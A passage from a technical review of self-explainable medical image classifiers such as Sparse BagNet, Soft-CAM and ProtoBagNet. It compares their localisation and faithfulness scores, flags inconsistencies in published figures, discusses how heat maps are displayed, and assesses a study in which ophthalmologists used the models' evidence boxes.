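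### TTE-CAM's scores

TTE-CAM avoids this problem because copying the weights leaves the predictions unchanged. Djoumessi and Berens also included plain CAM in their comparison, which the Soft-CAM comparison did not. They used $k=10$ for localisation and deletion.

| Map | Localisation: retina | Deletion: retina | Activation precision: X-ray | Deletion: X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTE-CAM | 0.33 | 0.629 | 0.12 | 0.953 |
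| CAM | 0.33 | 0.629 | 0.12 | 0.953 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.39 | 0.629 | 0.13 | 0.953 |
| LayerCAM | 0.31 | 0.644 | 0.12 | 0.955 |
| Score-CAM | 0.28 | 0.668 | 0.13 | 0.959 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.39 | 0.605 | 0.12 | 0.963 |

TTE-CAM and CAM have the same average on every measure. They differ only in the spread of their localisation scores, which is 0.28 for TTE-CAM and 0.29 for CAM. The bias could cause this difference, because only TTE-CAM's map includes it and it can change which weak patches count as positive.

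CAM and Grad-CAM have identical deletion scores on both datasets, which suggests that they ranked the patches in the same order. Their top ten patches should then overlap the same lesions, so the difference between their localisation scores of 0.33 and 0.39 probably arose later, when the code selected which patches to count.

### Published figures that need checking

Several of Soft-CAM's figures conflict with one another or with the algebra. Anyone citing them should check the published version and rerun the code.

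The largest conflict is on OCT, where the unpenalised map scored 0.46 for localisation and Grad-CAM on the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.15. On the same ResNet, the two maps differ only in scale, the bias and the removal of negative values. Separate training runs can produce somewhat different maps, but the gaps on retinal photographs and X-rays were only 0.03 and 0.01. Running plain CAM on the converted network would show where the fault lies. A score of about 0.46 would place it in the Grad-CAM comparison or the ordinary network, while a score of about 0.15 would mean the code treats equivalent maps differently.

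The OCT localisation scores of all five post-hoc methods at $k=15$ are also the same for ResNet-50 and VGG-16: 0.12, 0.11, 0.15, 0.36 and 0.30. At $k=30$, only Score-CAM's score differs, at 0.07 for one network and 0.08 for the other. Two different networks are very unlikely to match this closely on every method, and their deletion scores differ, so the most likely explanation is a copying error. The OCT comparison for at least one of the networks therefore can't be trusted, and the tables don't show which one.

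VGG-16's activation consistency scores have a similar problem, because all four values for OCT (0.75 and 0.51 without the penalty, 0.35 and 0.95 with it) reappear for chest X-rays. For ResNet-50 on retinal photographs, one passage gives positive shares of 0.55 without the penalty and 0.27 with it, while the appendix table gives 0.28 and 0.55.

It is also unclear how many patches each localisation score covers. The penalised ResNet map scored 0.52 on retinal photographs and 0.86 on OCT at both $k=15$ and $k=30$, although precision normally falls as weaker patches are included. The code may count only positive patches, and these maps may have fewer than 15. If so, the test was easier for them than for Guided Backpropagation, which fell from 0.36 to 0.23 on OCT. But the consistency score implies that 23% of positions on diseased OCT scans, or roughly 50 patches, were positive, and this does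 not fit that explanation. An assessor should record how many patches each map contributes.

Grad-CAM's activation precision on X-rays is 0.525 in Soft-CAM but 0.13 in TTE-CAM. The difference may come from how TTE-CAM processed its maps, since all six methods it tested scored between 0.12 and 0.13, whereas scores in Soft-CAM ranged from 0.286 to 0.654. The processing may have left a low positive value across most of each map, for example by rescaling the lowest value to zero. Activation precision would then mostly measure how much of the image the boxes cover.

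These problems weaken the claim that the maps are better than post-hoc ones, particularly on OCT, where the reported advantage is largest. They don't affect the proof that the cells average to the logit.

### When the most faithful map is not the one experts prefer

Djoumessi and Berens found that the map with the best deletion score was not always the one that best matched the experts' annotations. They write that for ResNet-50 on chest X-rays, the unpenalised map localised best and the penalised map had the best deletion score. In their tables, however, the penalised map localised better, scoring 0.78 at $k=15$ against 0.74 for the unpenalised map, and the two had equal deletion scores. A clearer example is VGG-16 on retinal photographs, where Grad-CAM tied for the best localisation score, 0.65, but had the worst deletion score, 0.79.

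Djoumessi and Berens call for evaluations that balance the two qualities. But averaging two different qualities into one score would hide useful information. Eshghi and colleagues point out that a sharp map can be unfaithful and a faithful one can expose a shortcut. If a chest X-ray network relies on lettering on the image, a faithful map should highlight the lettering and so score badly against a radiologist's boxes. Choosing the map with the higher localisation score would then hide the fault that the assessor most needs to find.

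The two measures are more useful side by side for individual images:

| | The top regions overlap marked lesions | They do not overlap marked lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding them lowers confidence | The network probably uses the lesions | The network may use a shortcut or a lesion the expert missed, or the fill may have disturbed it |
| Hiding them has little effect | Other lesions may be enough for the diagnosis, or the score may come from pixels outside the regions | The map may be misplaced, or the image may contain no strong evidence |

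For the top-right case, the builder can try another fill and show the region to an expert who doesn't know how the model ranked it. For the bottom-left case, hiding all the marked lesions at once shows whether the others were keeping confidence high. If confidence is still high, the outside-pixel test can locate the remaining evidence.

Whether localisation or faithfulness should count for more depends on what the map is for. A clinic that wants help finding lesions needs good localisation, and may reasonably prefer a map that experts find accurate even if it explains the classifier imperfectly. An assessor deciding whether to trust the classifier first needs a map that faithfully explains its decisions.

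The lasso penalty makes this choice less obvious because it changes the network as well as the map. Better localisation after retraining may mean that the network relies more on lesions, which would be an improvement. It may also mean that the penalty has removed weak evidence from the map and the network has lost some correct diagnoses as a result, as happened with severe retinopathy in Sparse BagNet. A builder who selects the penalty by localisation should keep a separate set of annotated images for the final test.

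## Showing the map to a user

A poor display can make an accurate map misleading. The builder has to choose which classes to show, what to do with negative scores, how to assign colours, how to enlarge the grid and which regions to mark. These choices don't affect the model's predictions, so measuring the model's accuracy won't reveal a bad choice.

### Which map and which signs

With two classes and average pooling, the difference map is the one to show. With more classes, a single map can hide conflicting evidence. In the Sparse BagNet paper, Djoumessi and colleagues print the maps for all five retinopathy grades side by side, with the predicted probability under each. In one photograph, small lesions supported moderate disease while larger damage near the edge supported the most severe grade. A doctor who saw only one of those maps would miss the conflict. The display can start with the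 maps for the predicted grade and the runner-up and show the others on request.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) describes two ways to draw a map with positive and negative values. One takes absolute values. This is a bad choice for an evidence map, because a cell at −5, which lowers the class score, looks the same as a cell at 5, which raises it. The other uses different colours for the two signs, as Sparse BagNet's maps do with red for disease and blue for healthy tissue.

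Many displays set negative scores to zero, which looks cleaner. But a healthy retina with strong evidence against disease then produces the same blank map as an image with no evidence for or against disease.

### One colour scale for all images

Most software divides each map by its own maximum before colouring it. The table shows the effect on two difference maps of four cells each.

| | Image A | Image B |
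|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 12, 3, −1, −2 | 0.6, 0.15, −0.05, −0.1 |
| Disease probability | 95% | 54% |
| Divided by the image's own maximum | 1, 0.25, −0.08, −0.17 | 1, 0.25, −0.08, −0.17 |
| Divided by 12 for both images | 1, 0.25, −0.08, −0.17 | 0.05, 0.01, 0, −0.01 |

The two maps are identical when scaled separately, although the evidence in image B is twenty times weaker and the model is almost undecided about it. On a common scale, the map for image B is nearly blank.

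Min-max scaling, which maps each image's lowest score to 0 and its highest to 1, is worse because it also moves zero. In a healthy image, scores of −1, −2, −4 and −5 become 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0, so the cell with the weakest evidence against disease gets the colour of a lesion. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) points out that one unusually low value can brighten nearly the whole image. If the last cell of image A were −40 instead of −2, the cell at −1 would rise from 0.07 to 0.75.

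*Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) recommends a single normalising value for a whole set of images. Using the overall maximum is risky because one extreme cell would make all the others pale. *Visualization for Multivariate Gaussian Anomaly Detection in Images* (2023) instead ends the scale at the 99th percentile of all values in the dataset, and cells above that share the strongest colour. For an evidence map, the builder can calculate this limit once on validation images, then use the same colour scale for every class, running from the negative of the limit to the limit with white at zero.

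A shared colour scale can hide weak evidence that matters. In their 2025 study of Sparse BagNet in *PLOS Digital Health*, Djoumessi and colleagues note that some of the regions they marked as suspicious have no visible colour on the map despite having positive scores. Marking these regions separately or printing their scores solves this.

### Enlarging the grid and setting a threshold

Showing each cell as a plain square makes the map's real resolution obvious. For builders who prefer smooth interpolation, it is better to interpolate before removing negative scores, because otherwise the colour for disease spreads into cells that count against disease. Halfway between neighbouring cells of 10 and −10, the interpolated value is 0, but it is 5 if the software sets −10 to zero first.

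*Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) describes three displays: a heat map, contour lines, and a binary mask that marks only the regions above a threshold. A mask leaves more of the image visible, but the threshold determines which regions count as evidence. A threshold at half of each image's maximum would mark one cell in image A and one in image B. A fixed threshold of 2 would mark two cells in A and none in B. The fixed threshold better reflects the model's output here.

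If the network has a small receptive field, the builder can draw a box around exactly the pixels used to compute each high score. This doesn't work for ResNet-50, because the box would cover most of the image.

### The study with ophthalmologists

The *PLOS Digital Health* study tested boxes of this kind on doctors. Six ophthalmologists with 4 to 17 years of experience (median 9) took part, three of them authors of the paper. They had to decide whether retinal photographs showed any retinopathy, including mild disease, and had no other clinical information. There were three tasks of 60 images each:

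- In the first, the readers had no help from the model.
- In the second, they saw the model's prediction and its confidence.
- In the third, they also saw up to twelve boxes of 33×33 pixels around the patches with the most evidence for disease.

The readers never saw the heat map itself. Each set of 60 had 20 healthy eyes, 20 with mild disease and 20 with moderate disease. The model had classified 15 in each group correctly, so its accuracy was 75% by design, compared with 90.6% on the full test set.

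| | No help | Prediction | Prediction and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all images | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Accuracy, healthy | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy, mild disease | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Accuracy, moderate disease (calculated from the other rows) | 78.3% | 81.7% | 80.8% |
| Time per image | 15.2 s | 15.9 s | 11.7 s |
| Readers' confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

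In its summary of the study, the thesis *Self-Explainable Machine Learning for Medical Image Analysis* credits Sparse BagNet's explanations with a 17% improvement in accuracy and a reduction of about 25% in decision time. The accuracy figure is the gain of 17.5 percentage points, or 29% in relative terms, from no help to prediction and boxes. With six readers and 60 images, each task produced 360 answers, of which 220 were correct without help, 273 with the prediction and 283 with the boxes added. The prediction therefore accounts for 53 of the 63 additional correct answers, and the boxes for 10. The paper's introduction also links the 17.5% to mild disease, but the gain there was 25 points.

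Readers took 23% less time to decide with the boxes than with no help, and 26% less than with the prediction alone. The time saving seems to come from the boxes, because the prediction alone did not make readers faster. Readers' confidence did not change significantly.

Djoumessi and colleagues conclude that the explanations helped most with difficult decisions. Compared with showing the prediction alone, adding the boxes led to 14 more correct answers on mild disease and four fewer on healthy and moderate images combined. This is plausible, since mild disease may show only a few tiny lesions that are easy to overlook. But for mild disease, the difference between the prediction alone and the prediction with boxes was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

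The paper does not report randomizing the order of the tasks, so practice may have contributed to the faster decisions in the third task. No task showed boxes without a prediction or boxes from a post-hoc method, so the study can't show that a built-in map helps doctors more than an ordinary heat map would. Two-thirds of the images showed disease, compared with 27% in the dataset they came from, so the gains may differ in routine screening.

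### When the model was wrong

Doctors may follow a wrong prediction more readily when boxes seem to support it. On the 15 images per task that the model had misclassified, neither form of help changed accuracy significantly. Djoumessi and colleagues conclude that the model's errors did not harm the readers' decisions. But with only 90 answers per task, the study could have missed a moderate harm. Readers decided faster on these images with boxes than with the prediction alone (p = 0.003), which is a reason for caution because a wrong prediction calls for more checking.

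The paper reports that the boxes improved accuracy over the prediction alone on images the model got right, with p below 0.0001. That p-value is hard to reconcile with a total gain of ten answers and almost no difference on the misclassified images, so it may be a misprint.

Two clinicians also reviewed 30 images that the model had wrongly labelled as diseased with more than 75% confidence. The boxes typically contained real signs of disease, such as microaneurysms, but too few or too mild for a diagnosis. Other boxes contained unrelated findings, such as opacities in the gel that fills the eye. In these cases, the boxes let a doctor see what might have led to the wrong label and overrule it.

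### Lesions and outside datasets

Three ophthalmologists marked lesions on 65 test images, 20 with mild and 45 with moderate disease. According to the text, 96.0% of the boxes contained a marked lesion, but the table gives 94.1%, which is also the lower end of the text's confidence interval. Of the boxes from Guided Backpropagation on a ResNet-50, 65.6% contained a marked lesion.

Precision was 97.0% on moderate disease but only 78.3% on mild disease. About one box in five was therefore empty at the mild stage, where readers seemed to benefit most, though the paper calls the difference minor. The authors did not measure how many lesions the boxes missed.

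On five outside datasets with marked lesions, Sparse BagNet's precision ranged from 65.6% to 96.5%, and Guided Backpropagation's ranged from 0% to 33.6%. The 0% is suspicious, because even randomly placed boxes should sometimes hit a lesion across 84 diseased eyes. Sparse BagNet's lowest precision came from a dataset in which experts had marked only two types of lesion.

Without retraining, Sparse BagNet's accuracy ranged from 77.3% to 97.3% across the ten outside datasets. Its sensitivity varied more, from 66.2% to 98.2%. At the lowest sensitivity, it missed about a third of diseased eyes, and a missed eye may have no boxes to alert the doctor. The readers saw only images from the original collection, so their results may not apply to other clinics.

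*Clinically Interpretable Deep Learning via Sparse BagNets for Epiretinal Membrane* reports a second user study, on a disease in which a thin membrane forms on the retina. The study found that Sparse BagNet's explanations matched ophthalmologists' expertise well, which is encouraging but doesn't show that the explanations improve diagnoses.

### From where the evidence lies to what it is

In the Soft-CAM paper, Djoumessi and Berens distinguish explanations of "where" from explanations of "why". An evidence map explains "where", so a high score could come from a haemorrhage, a speck of dust or a reflection. A doctor can enlarge the patch and name what is there, but that is the doctor's interpretation and may not match what the network detected.

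Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues (2024), in *This actually looks like that*, address this with ProtoBagNet, which compares patches with learned prototypes. It uses the BagNet backbone, so each prototype corresponds to a 33×33-pixel patch of a real training image. For each cell, the network computes the squared distance $d$ between the cell's features and the prototype's, and converts it into a similarity:

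$$s = \log\frac{d+1}{d+\epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Distances of 0.1, 1 and 10 give similarities of about 2.4, 0.7 and 0.1. The network averages the five highest similarities for each prototype and combines these averages into class scores. It has five prototypes for drusen and five for healthy scans. An extra training term pushes the prototypes apart, because without it the network learned duplicates.

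An ophthalmologist who saw the five disease prototypes without their surroundings could describe each one, for example as "soft drusen" or as drusen with thinning of the layer above. On 40 annotated scans, 84% of the patches most similar to these prototypes contained marked drusen. When Djoumessi and colleagues hid everything except the patches the network had used, the area under the curve fell only from 0.9918 to 0.9916. The design nearly guarantees this, since the score depends only on those patches. Hiding the disease patches as well lowered the predicted probability of drusen by 0.42 on average.

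However, ProtoBagNet was less accurate, scoring 96.8% on the test set, compared with 99.4% for ResNet-50 and 99.8% for ProtoPNet, an earlier prototype network with much larger patches. It made 16 errors in 498 scans, while the other two made three and one, though the paper calls its accuracy comparable. Patches that are close in feature space also may not be medically similar. In one scan, ProtoBagNet highlighted deposits that the ophthalmologist did not consider typical drusen. The *PLOS Digital Health* paper adds that prototype networks are hard to use for diseases with many small, scattered lesions, such as retinopathy.

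Boubekki and Clemmensen get their prototypes by applying k-means clustering to a trained network, as KMEx does. KMEx clusters pooled features, which discards their positions, whereas their B4 version clusters the features of individual cells, separately for each class. To classify a new image, B4 assigns each cell to the nearest cluster centre and predicts the class with the most cells. The display colours the cells by cluster and shows the training patches closest to each centre, so a user can see what pattern each region resembles.

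A version called B234 combines features from the network's last three blocks. Earlier blocks have finer grids, so B234's maps are more detailed, but it classifies less well.

| Test accuracy | Handwritten digits | Ten everyday object classes | 200 bird species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet-34 | 99.4% | 86.1% | 79.1% |
| KMEx | 99.4% | 85.6% | 78.6% |
| B4 | 99.4% | 85.5% | 75.2% |
| B234 | 98.5% | 77.9% | 52.8% |

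Boubekki and Clemmensen report that B234's more meaningful maps come with a "slight reduction in predictive performance". That description is accurate for the digits but not for the birds, where performance fell by 26 points.

Counting cells is also a poor rule for small lesions, a case these datasets do not test. If a haemorrhage fills 12 of 256 cells, the other 244 show healthy tissue. Diseased training images are also mostly healthy tissue, so many of the disease class's centres would represent healthy tissue, and the vote could depend on chance differences in the background. A builder can avoid this by classifying with the evidence layer and using the clusters only to label its high-scoring cells. Accuracy then stays the same, but the labels are a post-hoc explanation and need their own test.
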